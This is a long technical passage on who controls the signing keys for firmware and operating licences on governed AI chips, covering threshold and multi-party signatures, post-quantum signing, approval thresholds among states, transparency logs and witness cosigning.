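The second row would look worse for access keys if a scheme covered messages as well as phones. Messaging apps such as Signal use forward secrecy, which means they create a new key for each session and soon discard it, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read messages recorded last year. Schneier on Security's *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor* repeats an earlier warning by a group of cryptographers that exceptional access would force developers to reverse this practice. Signing keys do not conflict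 with forward secrecy, because a vendor can sign an update without any record of old messages.

Who notices misuse of a signing key depends on whom it hurts. If someone signs malicious software for a phone, the phone's owner is the victim, and the owner or a security company has strong reason to find and publish the file. The same is true of firmware that tightens the rules on a governed chip, because the owner sees the chip slow down, has the file and can show it to others.

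A chip's owner has a reason to keep quiet about firmware that loosens a rule. The victim is the government that wrote the rule, which may never see the chip. Attestation would expose a thief's firmware because it would not be on Nvidia's list, but a smuggler can avoid the check by not connecting the chip to the attestation service.

Green's point about revocation is also weaker when the owner benefits from the stolen key. Revocation reaches a device only through an update. A phone owner installs that update for protection, but a chip owner who has just escaped a compute cap has no reason to install it. Expiring firmware would not make the owner update either, because a thief with the key can sign firmware that never expires. The vendor could still protect every owner who wanted protection, which is all that revocation has to do on a phone.

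### Nvidia's statement

In August 2025 Nvidia, whose customers would have to accept any such rules, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It was responding to proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely, and to suspicions that such controls already existed. The company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and noted that hospitals, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars rely on these chips. It called Clipper a failure of policy and technology, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

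Some people suggested phone features such as remote wipe as a model for GPUs. Nvidia replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". It said it had always supported software for diagnostics, monitoring and timely patching, with the user's knowledge and consent.

Nvidia's denial concerns functions that are in the chip now. The company did not discuss who can sign its firmware or what a signed update could change. Even if the denial is entirely true, a signer could later add a shutdown function to any GPU whose owner installs the update.

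Consent is the part of the statement most relevant to signing. It is a real difference from Clipper, whose users could not refuse a particular decryption, but GPU owners would have little choice about updating if their firmware expired. Owners also usually know only what is in the release notes. Optional software can become compulsory too, and Nvidia plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory at specialist cloud companies abroad.

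Nvidia also objected to kill switches as "single points of failure" and argued for several layers of protection, so that no one weakness could shut down a system. A signing key that one company controls could also be a single point of failure. Nvidia may well have layers of internal control around its key, but it does not describe any in the statement. The company treats signed patches as normal maintenance and remote control as a backdoor. That distinction works as long as patches only fix faults, but a governance rule in firmware would put maintenance and remote control in the same file.

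### How often a governed chip needs a signature

The critics of CLEAR relied heavily on the claim that vendors rarely use their signing keys. Whether vendors would also use them rarely for governed chips depends on how many chips one signature can serve.

One firmware signature covers every chip of a model. A vendor with $M$ models that releases firmware $r$ times a year for each makes $M \times r$ signatures a year, however many chips it has sold. Assuming ten models and quarterly releases, that is 40 signatures a year, few enough for staff to schedule each one and for Bellovin's extra layers of protection to be practical. Firmware that expires every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, fits the same schedule.

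Phones complicate the claim because Apple, according to Levy's article, adds a unique ID and signs the software each time a user updates. It therefore signs for each device as well as for each release. Green puts Apple's active devices at about a billion. If each updated once a month, Apple would make some 33 million signatures a day. This supports Ozzie's argument that companies can run key systems at scale. But a server that signs for each device presumably only has to confirm that Apple has released that version, not judge whether a police force has a valid warrant.

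Operating licences are closer to the access key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block stops part of the chip's work unless it has a recent licence. A licence is valid only for a random number that the block has just generated, so the authoriser cannot prepare licences in advance and the owner cannot reuse them.

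To estimate how likely it is that a random number would repeat, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. Petrie does not use these figures to work out a daily workload, but multiplying them together gives one:

$$10^3 \times 10^6 \times 2 = 2 \times 10^9$$

That is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. An access key for the FBI's 7,800 locked devices a year would have been used about 21 times a day.

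Computers can sign that fast, and far fewer signatures could be enough. An authoriser could combine many random numbers into one hash, sign the hash once and send each block a short proof that its number was included. In principle, a few signatures a day could then serve all million chips, if each block had room for the circuitry to check the proof.

Batching would reduce the number of signatures, but requests from outside would still arrive all day. In Petrie's design, a block's allowance drops to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that restarts after a power cut needs new licences immediately. The licence key therefore has to be available at all hours, not kept in a vault and brought out on scheduled dates. The authoriser also has to know which chip each random number came from. Otherwise the owner of a permitted chip could submit numbers from a smuggled one and pass the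 licences on, much as Tromer's criminal would have used the police to get a victim's PIN.

The theft of a licence key would also be hard to detect. The thief could produce unlimited licences, and the owners who used them would have no reason to report it. Unlike an access key, though, a stolen licence key would reveal no data, past or future, and it could not change a chip's firmware. If a vendor kept its firmware key offline and ran a separate licence key online, the ordinary-risk view would fit the firmware key well and the licence key badly.

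Petrie suggests several ways to limit the damage. One is to use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key could unlock only one batch. Another is to make licences last for days, mainly so that chips can keep working through a network failure. If each licence lasted a week, the blocks would need about 143 million licences a day. With 100 batches, each key would still have to sign about 1.4 million a day.

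Petrie also considers the opposite danger, that an attacker destroys every copy of the licence key and permanently disables the chips. The remedy is encrypted backups in several places. Phone users don't need the vendor to protect an access key in this way, because if the vendor lost it, their phones would stay locked to police but keep working for them. The authoriser of a governed chip has to guard against both theft and loss, and each backup that protects against loss creates another copy that could be stolen.

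## The case for requiring several parties to sign

Making more copies of a signing key reduces the risk of losing it but increases the risk of theft. Dividing signing authority among several parties helps with both. If a chip requires signatures from any three of five keys, a thief with two keys cannot authorise firmware, and the group can still authorise it after losing two keys.

Multi-party signing also weakens the comparison with escrow. A vendor that signs alone can rewrite the rules on every chip of a model, but under a k-of-n rule, each chip accepts an update only if at least $k$ of $n$ named parties have signed it. An early memo on updatable rules, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), already included firmware under multilateral control, with multisignature contracts as one way to arrange it.

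### How the chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The chip has a list of authorised signers, each with a public key, and the number $k$. An update arrives with a bundle of signatures, each labelled with the name of its supposed signer. The check goes like this:

1. The chip hashes the whole firmware file with SHA-256.
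2. It starts an empty set of valid signers.
3. It takes the first signature and looks up the label. If the name is not on the list, it ignores the signature.
4. If that signer is already in the set, it ignores the signature.
5. Otherwise it checks the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If the signature passes, the signer joins the set.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for the remaining signatures. As soon as the set has $k$ members, it accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

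Suppose $k = 3$ and the list names A, B, C, D and E. A bundle contains two signatures from A, one from an unknown F, a corrupted one from C, and good ones from D and E. The chip counts A once, skips F and C, counts D, and accepts the file when it reaches E.

The fourth step stops one signer from voting twice by comparing names, not keys. If the list had the same key under two names, one signature could count as two votes, so somebody has to vet the list. All the signers sign the same hash, so they approve exactly the same file, and they can sign separately, in any order and days apart.

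The threshold can also depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a parameter within a set range could take fewer votes. On the chip with a compute cap, three signatures might be enough to move the cap between $3 \times 10^{21}$ and $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, while new code for counting operations might need all five.

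### Separate signatures and threshold signatures

In that check, every party has its own key, so the bundle shows who signed. With a threshold signature, the parties instead each hold a share of one key and jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature, which the chip checks against one public key. NIST, the standards agency that was to hold one set of Clipper key components, says the purpose of such schemes is to distribute trust in how people create, store and use secret keys.

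The best-known example is FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force published as RFC 9591 in 2024. It produces Schnorr signatures, a type of elliptic-curve signature. The secret key is a number $s$, and the public key is $P = sG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on the curve. To sign a file $m$, a lone signer picks a random number $r$, computes $R = rG$ and $c = H(R, P, m)$, where $H$ is a hash function, and releases $R$ and $z = r + cs$. Anyone can check that $zG = R + cP$.

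To let any three of five parties sign, the group uses a random polynomial $f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2$ and gives party $i$ the share $s_i = f(i)$. Three points fix a parabola, so three shares determine $s$, while two shares leave every value of $s$ possible. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) For parties 1, 2 and 3, the formula is

$$s = 3s_1 - 3s_2 + s_3$$

The three parties can sign without ever computing the private key $s$. Each picks its own random number $r_i$, then party 1 computes $z_1 = r_1 + 3cs_1$, party 2 computes $z_2 = r_2 - 3cs_2$, and party 3 computes $z_3 = r_3 + cs_3$. The three results add up to $r + cs$, where $r = r_1 + r_2 + r_3$, which is a valid signature under the group's key. FROST also requires each party to commit to two random numbers for every signature, because if each committed to only one, an attacker could combine many simultaneous signing sessions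 into a forgery. Signing takes two rounds of messages.

Threshold signing appeals to chipmakers because it requires no change to a chip that already checks the right type of signature. Instead of Schnorr signatures, many chips check ECDSA, a different elliptic-curve scheme. Its formula does not split into a simple sum, but researchers have built threshold versions of it too.

The drawback for governance is that the chip's signature check gives the same result whether three parties cooperated or one party used the whole key. An owner who wants to know whether the vendor has shared its signing authority therefore has to trust whoever ran the key generation. A dealer who made the key and handed out the shares may have kept a copy of the whole key. The parties can avoid this by generating the key jointly, but not for chips already on sale, because the vendor had the whole key when it made them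 and splitting it now would not erase old copies.

The signature also does not show who took part. That matters when a state might secretly sign something, such as an extension that keeps old rules in force in its own data centres. With separate signatures, an inspector who found the extension could tell who had signed it. Petrie and Aarne point out that a stakeholder can prove it signed an update by producing the signature, but that proving it did not sign one is much harder and would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key.

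### Threshold signatures that resist quantum computers

Petrie and Aarne also want the signatures to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could work out any RSA or elliptic-curve secret key from its public key, so requiring five signers would be no safer than requiring one. The main replacement for these signature schemes is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204.

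ML-DSA signing is hard to split among several parties. Its basic equation resembles the Schnorr one, but the secret numbers have to stay small, and the signer discards any result that is too large because releasing it would leak information about the key. Multiplying shares by factors like the 3 and −3 above makes small numbers big. The scheme also rounds an intermediate value before hashing it, and the sum of the parties' rounded shares can differ from the rounded total. If two parties each hold 1.4, their rounded shares add up to 2, but the true total of 2.8 rounds to 3.

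An early workaround was to hide the large numbers with random noise. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), this works for any threshold but produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size, which an ordinary ML-DSA verifier will not accept. According to the same paper, typical demand is for thresholds such as 16 of 32.

Compatible schemes arrived in 2026. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026), a USENIX Security paper from August, describes what is arguably the first scheme fully compatible with the standard. Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, present another that works for any number of parties and have implemented it at all three of the standard's security levels. One version takes a single round of messages but requires the parties to trust a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor. The other needs no enclave,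 but it takes two rounds once a signing request arrives and assumes that most of the parties are honest.

Kao and Chang also prove that if a compatible scheme reveals a certain sum of its signers' random numbers, an attacker can recover the key after about $2^{30}$ signatures, or 1.07 billion, at the middle security level. A vendor that signs firmware 40 times a year would take about 27 million years to reach that limit. But Petrie's off-switch design could require two billion operating licences a day without batching, and a single key signing them all would reach the limit in about 13 hours. If each of the design's billion security blocks needed only one licence a week, and 100 keys shared the work, each key would sign about 1.4 million licences a day and reach the limit in about two years.

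NIST has not chosen a threshold standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited public submissions in January 2026. Teams must preview their plans before submitting a full package, and *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) set an October deadline for the packages. That deadline slipped, and by late November NIST had not set a new one. It had collected 60 previews by then, including three for threshold ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), two for hash-based signatures and one for Falcon, another post-quantum scheme. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported patents or pending patents that may cover their work, which could be awkward for a chip design that is supposed to be open.

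A governed chip does not need threshold ML-DSA if it can count separate signatures, each made by one party with standard ML-DSA. In Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, a signature at the highest ML-DSA level takes 4,627 bytes, according to CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains the design. Three signatures take about 14 kilobytes, which is small compared with a firmware image, and the chip's fuses need to hold only a hash of the list of public keys. Threshold ML-DSA matters mainly for chips whose fixed boot code can check only one signature.

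### Who must agree to what

How many parties should have to agree depends on the decision. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie describe a basic configuration for an international agreement. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would have their public keys built into each chip's guarantee processor at assembly. All of them would have to sign a new rule, but a majority could extend the life of the current one. Separately, they suggest that an operating licence from any one of several major states might be enough to keep a chip running.

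With five states, that gives the following:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a new rule | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the current rule | 3 | 3 |
| Renew a chip's licence | 1 | 5 |

A bad new rule does harm once owners have to install it, so any one approver can block it. Refusing to renew also does harm, because the chips lock down, so the scheme requires several states to refuse together. If the states quarrel, the chips keep running under the last set of rules they all signed.

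Any new rule, whether it adds or relaxes a restriction, therefore needs every approver's signature, while permission to carry on needs only a few. On the chip with a compute cap, no single state could tighten the cap against a rival or lift it for a favoured company, so the unanimity rule protects the public as well as the owner.

Requiring several parties to sign has drawbacks, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Agreement takes longer with more approvers. The most risk-tolerant approver in effect decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is more likely to include a very tolerant one. Worse, a state that had found a secret way around the rules could veto any attempt to tighten them and remain the only state not bound by them.

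Extensions need a majority because a single signature would let one state secretly keep the old rule for itself, while too high a requirement would allow a few states to threaten to let everyone's chips lapse. With three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could still secretly keep the old rule for themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver could keep its key in a device that puts a serial number on everything it signs, which would prevent the approver from signing two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

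The licence rule is the most lenient of all, and it gives up a good deal of control. A government cannot make smuggled chips stop working if any other licensing state is willing to renew their licences.

The main alternative to unanimity is voting, where each state holds one or more votes and an update needs $k$ of $n$ votes. Large companies might also negotiate votes. Voting can keep a single member from blocking an update, but it also lets a coalition pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block such a rule alone.

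How many is enough? If $b$ votes stay away, $n - b$ remain, and the update fails when $n - b < k$. The smallest number of votes that can block is therefore

$$b = n - k + 1$$

Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs $n - k$ votes to block an update, which is one too few. Suppose there are nine votes ($n$) and an update needs six ($k$). A state with three votes, or $n - k$, cannot block the update because the other six are enough to pass it. The state would need four. A negotiator who relied on the published figure could therefore accept too few votes for a veto.

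### What the thresholds do to the odds

If $k$ of $n$ parties must sign an update, any $n - k + 1$ of them can block it by refusing. Raising $k$ by one means a bad update needs one more signature, but it also reduces by one the number of parties needed to block a good update.

Some invented odds show how steep the trade-off is. Suppose there are five signers. In a given year each has a 5% chance of compromise, meaning that a thief or a corrupt insider can get its signature on a bad file. Each also has a 10% chance of refusing any particular legitimate update. Assume that all these events are independent. The chance that an attacker can get at least three signatures is

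$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.12\%$$

If each of five signers has an independent 10% chance of refusing, at least three will refuse about 0.9% of the time, which blocks a 3-of-5 update.

| Rule | Attacker can pass a bad update | Refusals block a good update |
|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
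| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The main attraction of a middling threshold is that a 3-of-5 rule is about 43 times less likely to be abused than a lone signer and about 12 times less likely to block an update. Requiring all five signatures makes abuse almost impossible, but about two in five updates fail. With quarterly updates, the chance that all four in a year go through is 12%.

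These odds also help explain why Aarne and Petrie would combine several thresholds. A new rule would fail 41% of the time, but a majority could still extend the old one, so the chips would lapse at most about 0.9% of the time. The licence would almost never fail for lack of a willing state. But an attacker would have a 23% chance of getting a licence from at least one of five states, so the licence rule is worse than a single signer at keeping banned chips switched off.

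Nobody has measured how likely a signer is to be compromised, and the results depend heavily on that probability. If each of five signers independently had a 20% chance of compromise, an attacker could defeat a 3-of-5 requirement about 5.8% of the time, which is lower than 20% but not negligible. Independence is the weakest assumption, because signers who use the same equipment or approve the same tampered file can all fail together. Refusals will also cluster, since states that disagree over one update are likely to disagree over the next.

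### What the software industry already does

Software distributors have used signature thresholds for years. Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson and colleagues set out The Update Framework in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). They assumed that some keys would leak and tried to limit what any one leaked key could do.

The framework separates signing into roles, each with its own keys and its own threshold. The root role specifies which keys belong to the other roles. The targets role signs the hashes of the actual files. A third role, now called snapshot, signs a list of the current versions so an attacker can't mix old and new parts. The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement of what is newest.

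The timestamp key has to be online all the time, so it is the easiest to steal, but a thief who has only that key cannot get malicious software accepted and can at worst hide new updates for a while. The root keys can do the most damage, so their holders keep them offline, use them rarely and can require several signatures. The same arrangement suits operating licences, where the key in constant use is the most exposed. A governed chip could accept routine licences signed by one online key and require signatures from several offline keys for any change to the rules, including which key signs licences.

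Caliptra is a small security block that chipmakers can build into a larger processor to check its firmware and report what is running. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began the project, and its specification covers data centre processors, including GPUs. Under Revision 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, both the vendor and the chip's owner, such as a cloud company, must sign Caliptra's firmware. The stated aim is for the vendor to vouch that the firmware is genuine and for the owner to ensure that only authorised updates are installed.

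How much protection the owner's signature provides depends on whether the chip has optional fuses for a hash of the owner's public key. If it has them and reports the value, Caliptra refuses to boot firmware that lacks the matching owner's signature. The hash covers a list of keys, so the owner can switch between them. Without the fuses, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image itself, so someone with the vendor's signing authority could insert their own key and sign with that too. The firmware would boot, but a remote checker could still notice the wrong key because Caliptra includes the owner key in its attestation.

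According to CHIPS Alliance, the vendor signs twice under this scheme, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a post-quantum key. Signing twice guards against a break in either type of cryptography, but it does not add a second party.

With the fuses in place, vendor-plus-owner signing is a 2-of-2 rule. It would largely answer the owner's complaint from the escrow comparison, because a vendor could no longer tighten the rules without the owner's signature. That protection would be much weaker if the old firmware expired. The arrangement would do almost nothing for the government, because a vendor that wanted to lift a compute cap for a favoured customer would need only that customer's signature, and the customer would gladly sign. A thief who stole the vendor's key to sell uncapped firmware could get the buyer's signature just as easily. A governance rule needs at least one required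 signer who would be worse off if the rule were removed, and Caliptra doesn't ensure that either the vendor or the owner meets that condition.

### A quorum that rewrites its own membership

Petrie and Aarne's design lets an update change the chip's rules for accepting later updates, including which parties can approve them and how many votes they need. A group needs some way to make such changes, because members lose keys and governments change. But whoever can pass one update can use it to keep control permanently.

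Under the 3-of-5 rule, A, B and C can sign an update with a new list that contains only the three of them and sets $k = 2$. D and E then have no vote on any chip that installs it. A and B can then sign a second update that removes C, which leaves two of the original five in control of the chips, although the original rule required three. D and E may notice, but they can stop this only by persuading owners not to install the first update.

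With a threshold signature, the takeover would not even need an update, because the public key stays the same when the shares change hands. Any three shareholders could issue new shares to a different group, and the chips would accept that group's signatures. The same property makes it hard to expel anyone, since any three former members who keep their old shares can still sign.

To change the root keys, The Update Framework requires a new root file signed by enough of the old keyholders and enough of the new ones. A device can therefore follow the change safely from one group to the next, and the old group cannot hand over to people who are unable to sign. The rule does not stop a hostile majority of the old group from appointing its allies.

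A higher threshold for membership changes gives more protection, but only if the chip can recognise a membership change. That is easy when the update is a data file containing a number. Complete firmware can contain anything, including new signature-counting code with a different $k$, so the highest threshold has to apply to all complete firmware. Otherwise, signers could use the lower threshold to get around the higher one.

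In the approver scheme, no approver can be removed without signing the update that removes it. This protects states that fear expulsion, but it also means that if one of five approvers permanently loses its key, the other four can extend the existing rules but can never change them or replace the missing member. Encrypted backups make such a loss less likely. A list of approvers that no update could alter would have the same defect, and it would keep a leaked key valid for the life of the chip.

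### A vendor that signs the layer beneath

Secure boot works in layers. If several parties must sign the top layer but the vendor alone signs a lower one, the vendor can replace the code that counts the signatures. New lower-layer firmware could set $k$, the number of signatures required, to 1, add the vendor's own key to the list or leave out the check. The vendor could then install top-layer firmware without the other parties' signatures.

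*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule enforcement module between an AI system and the machinery it controls, such as a car's steering and brakes. Any $M$ of $N$ authorised people could sign the rules, and the paper gives a parliamentary majority as an example. But a separate key signs the module, which contains the public key for checking the rules, so whoever signs the module can replace that public key and bypass the required signers. The paper presents the split as an advantage because policymakers can change rules without engineers. It offers a formal proof of security, but the attacker it considers is an AI system without physical access. Its nine attack paths include a leaked key and a compromised signing program, but not a legitimate keyholder who decides to sign a different module.

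Caliptra's layers also depend on one another. Its boot code checks the signatures on Caliptra's own firmware. For other firmware on the chip, Caliptra can use a signed manifest, which has its own vendor and owner keys. According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* documentation, the keys that sign Caliptra's firmware endorse the manifest's keys, so whoever controls the firmware keys also controls the manifest's keys. Both layers can require signatures from the vendor and the owner, so the vendor cannot use the firmware keys to avoid needing the owner's signature on the manifest, provided the owner's key is in the fuses.

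The most direct remedy is to put the k-of-n signature check in the fixed boot code and apply it to all firmware that can change, so that no vendor could slip a new layer in below it. But a mistake in the check would be permanent, and the other parties would have to review all the vendor's low-level firmware, including urgent security fixes, when they may only care about the part that contains the rules. Chips already on the market can't have this check, and Petrie and Aarne note that even adding rules to those chips' existing firmware would take the manufacturer's help.

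They also propose a design that depends less on the accelerator's maker. It puts the guarantee processor in the network interface, where it can inspect and block the data a chip exchanges with others. The guarantee processor could then control the accelerator's communication with the rest of the cluster, whatever firmware the accelerator's vendor had signed. This would help most with large training runs, which need many chips to share data, and less with work that fits on one chip. The network component also has a maker and a signing key. One of the existing products they suggest studying is Nvidia's ConnectX, and using it with Nvidia accelerators would mean relying on the same vendor again. In the longer term, they propose a new open-source processor that several manufacturers could use.

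For rival states, Aarne and Petrie consider using two guarantee processors, each designed and made by a different bloc. The device would lock down if their outputs did not match, so a bloc that changed its own processor could shut chips down but could not secretly loosen the rules. Both blocs would still have to trust the physical enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. To illustrate the expense, they imagine security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the hardware's price.

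An attacker with physical access to the chip may not need any signatures. A well-timed disturbance to the power supply, called a voltage glitch, can make an unprotected chip treat a failed signature check as a pass. Requiring five signatures instead of one does not prevent this attack.

Signature checks ultimately depend on the first list of public keys, which is written into the hardware at the factory. A manufacturer could give some chips a different list, and later signatures would not reveal it. Aarne and Petrie suggest on-site observers from each bloc, independent testing, and detailed examination of a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been altered and inspectors examined one device in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. With 100 altered devices, it would be under 10%.

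## The case for publishing every signed update

Publishing every update is a more modest safeguard than requiring several signatures, which makes a bad update harder to approve. A vendor could still change the rules on governed chips, but not secretly or for one chosen target. The chip enforces publication by refusing any signed update that arrives without proof of it.

A vendor could sign firmware that lifts the compute cap for one customer, and that customer would have no reason to tell anyone. If the chips ran only published firmware, the file would have to become public before the customer could use it. The same rule would expose a thief who stole the signing key and sold uncapped firmware, because the vendor would notice a published file that carried its signature but that it had never made.

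### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which every signed update must appear. Log operators arrange the entries in a tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree, so that a chip can check one entry without downloading the whole log.

Suppose a log has eight updates. The operator hashes each one to get $h_1$ to $h_8$. It then hashes these in pairs to get four hashes, the four in pairs to get two, and the last two to get one, called the root. A change to any update changes the root. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and this signed statement is the tree head.

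To prove that update 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only three hashes: $h_4$, the hash $h_{12}$ that covers updates 1 and 2, and the hash $h_{5678}$ that covers the last four. The chip hashes the update itself to get $h_3$ and then computes

$$p = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad q = H(h_{12}, p), \qquad \text{root} = H(q, h_{5678})$$

An inclusion proof shows that an update is in the log. The verifier combines the update's hash with the hashes in the proof and checks that the result matches the log's signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A vendor that signs 40 firmware releases a year would take 25,000 years to reach a million entries.

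With a second kind of proof, the operator shows that the log has only grown, meaning that the entries under yesterday's root are also the first entries under today's. Anyone who keeps old tree heads can then catch an operator who deletes or alters an entry. People who do this and read the new entries are called monitors. A log protects nobody without monitors, but one with 40 entries a year is easy to monitor.

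The method comes from the web, where browsers trust hundreds of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' public keys. Any one of them can issue a false certificate for any site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates. Google responded to such cases by developing Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs.

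### Two versions of one log

An inclusion proof shows that an update is under a particular root, but not that everyone else has the same root. In a split view, a dishonest operator keeps two trees, a public one and another that also contains a secret update, and signs both roots. The chip receives the second root with a valid inclusion proof, while the monitors see only the first. An honest operator's log is also at risk if a thief steals the log's key or a government orders the operator to sign.

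Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots would prove the fraud to anyone who had both. The usual defence, called gossip, is therefore for devices to pass the tree heads they have seen to each other or to auditors.

Ford's Freedom to Tinker post gives two reasons why gossip fails for software updates. The device compares tree heads only after it has accepted the update, and by then the new software can switch the comparison off. Anyone who controls the device or its internet connection can also stop it from sending tree heads. In the dispute with Apple, the FBI already had the phone and could have kept it offline. Ford estimated that an attacker could forge a certificate that passed Certificate Transparency, as it then worked, by compromising or coercing one certificate authority and two log operators.

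Gossip is even less useful on a governed chip. A phone's owner would want the comparison to happen, so an attacker has to prevent it. But a chip owner running illicit uncapped firmware also wants to prevent it, and controls the network. Keeping the chip offline would not look suspicious. Petrie and Aarne expect some operators to isolate their chips for security, and their *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows licences and updates to arrive by any channel.

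### Witnesses who sign before the chip installs

The alternative is to make publication a condition of installation. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, describe a scheme that Ford helped to design. Applied to a chip, it goes like this:

1. The vendor recruits a group of independent witnesses and puts their public keys in the chip alongside its own.
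2. When the vendor has new firmware to release, it sends the file to the witnesses.
3. Each witness runs quick automatic checks, such as whether the version number is new, then records the file publicly and signs it.
4. The vendor attaches the witnesses' signatures to the update.
5. The chip installs the update only if the vendor's signature is valid and enough witnesses have signed.

The chip does not need to contact anyone, because the witnesses' signatures come with the firmware file. An operator could carry the file and signatures into a sealed data centre on a memory stick. Someone who wants the chip to run secret firmware must control enough witnesses' keys as well as the vendor's. Otherwise, they must show the file to honest witnesses, who will publish it. The chip can check that a witness signed the file but not that the witness published it, so the scheme relies on witnesses to publish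 what they sign.

The chip counts witnesses as it would count signers under a k-of-n rule. Witnesses seldom have a reason to refuse because, unlike signers with a veto, they do not decide whether a rule is acceptable. The group can therefore be large and the threshold high. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and the chip requires eight. If each has an independent 5% chance of compromise, an attacker controls eight or more of them about once in 5.5 million cases, and still needs the vendor's signature. If each has a 10% chance of being offline, a legitimate update fails about 0.003% of the time. With the same invented odds, the 3-of-5 signing rule gave a 0.12% chance of compromise and a 0.9% chance of a failed update.

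The witnesses' independence is just as doubtful here, since eight witnesses in one country could all receive the same order on the same day. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into regions, each with its own threshold, and requiring a minimum number of regions to meet their thresholds.

The right threshold depends on what the witnesses sign. If they sign the firmware file and at most $f$ of them are corrupt, $f + 1$ signatures guarantee that at least one honest witness saw it. If they sign tree heads, $f + 1$ signatures may not prevent a split view. For example, if a log has ten honest witnesses and a threshold of five, the operator can show one history to five of them and a different one to the other five, and both versions will pass.

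The standard solution is to have $3f + 1$ witnesses and require $2f + 1$ signatures. With ten witnesses, that means seven signatures, which allows for three corrupt witnesses. Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four members, so two conflicting histories could both get seven signatures only if at least one honest witness signed both. An honest witness remembers the first history and refuses to sign a second that contradicts it.

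### Two images with one version number

Ford's Freedom to Tinker post illustrates what witnesses can notice without understanding the software. Suppose a government secretly orders Apple to sign a backdoored copy of iOS 11.2.1. If iPhones required witness signatures, Apple would have to send that copy to the witnesses, who would already have signed the ordinary 11.2.1. They could not tell which file had the backdoor, but they would see two different files with the same version number. Security companies could then compare the files to find what had changed.

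The government could ask for a less obvious version number, such as 11.2.1.1. The witnesses would then know of a signed version that hardly any phone had received, and Ford expects this would also attract scrutiny.

If a vendor had signed two almost identical firmware files for a governed chip, one with a compute cap and one without, comparing them could be quite revealing, because the difference might be only a few instructions and an analyst would know roughly where to look. But if the vendor regularly made special builds for testing or for large customers, the witnesses would have many harmless differences to investigate. They could more easily spot a secret favour if the vendor normally released one file per model.

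### The CoSi prototype

Thousands of separate witness signatures are slow to collect and check, so CoSi, a protocol by Syta and colleagues, combines them into one. Like FROST, it uses Schnorr signatures, but each witness has its own complete key instead of a share of a common one.

If witness $i$ has secret key $s_i$ and public key $P_i = s_iG$, the group's public key is the sum $P$ of all the $P_i$. A signing round has four steps:

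1. The vendor announces the round.
2. Each witness picks a random number $r_i$ and sends $R_i = r_iG$, and the sum of these is $R$.
3. The vendor computes $c = H(R, m)$, where $m$ is the file, and sends it to everyone.
4. Each witness returns $z_i = r_i - cs_i$, and the sum of these is $z$.

The collective signature is the pair $(c, z)$. A chip computes $zG + cP$, which should equal $R$, and checks that hashing the result with the file gives $c$. This takes the same amount of work for ten witnesses as for ten thousand.

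The witnesses form a tree. Each one adds its own number to those from the witnesses below it and sends the total up, so no machine has to communicate with the whole group. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them and the chip subtracts their public keys from $P$. A CoSi signature therefore shows which witnesses took part, unlike a threshold signature.

Adding up public keys could let a dishonest witness forge a joint signature. If witness A published $aG - P_B$ as its public key, the sum of A's and B's keys would be $aG$, and A alone could sign for both. CoSi prevents this by requiring every witness to prove that it knows the secret key for its public key.

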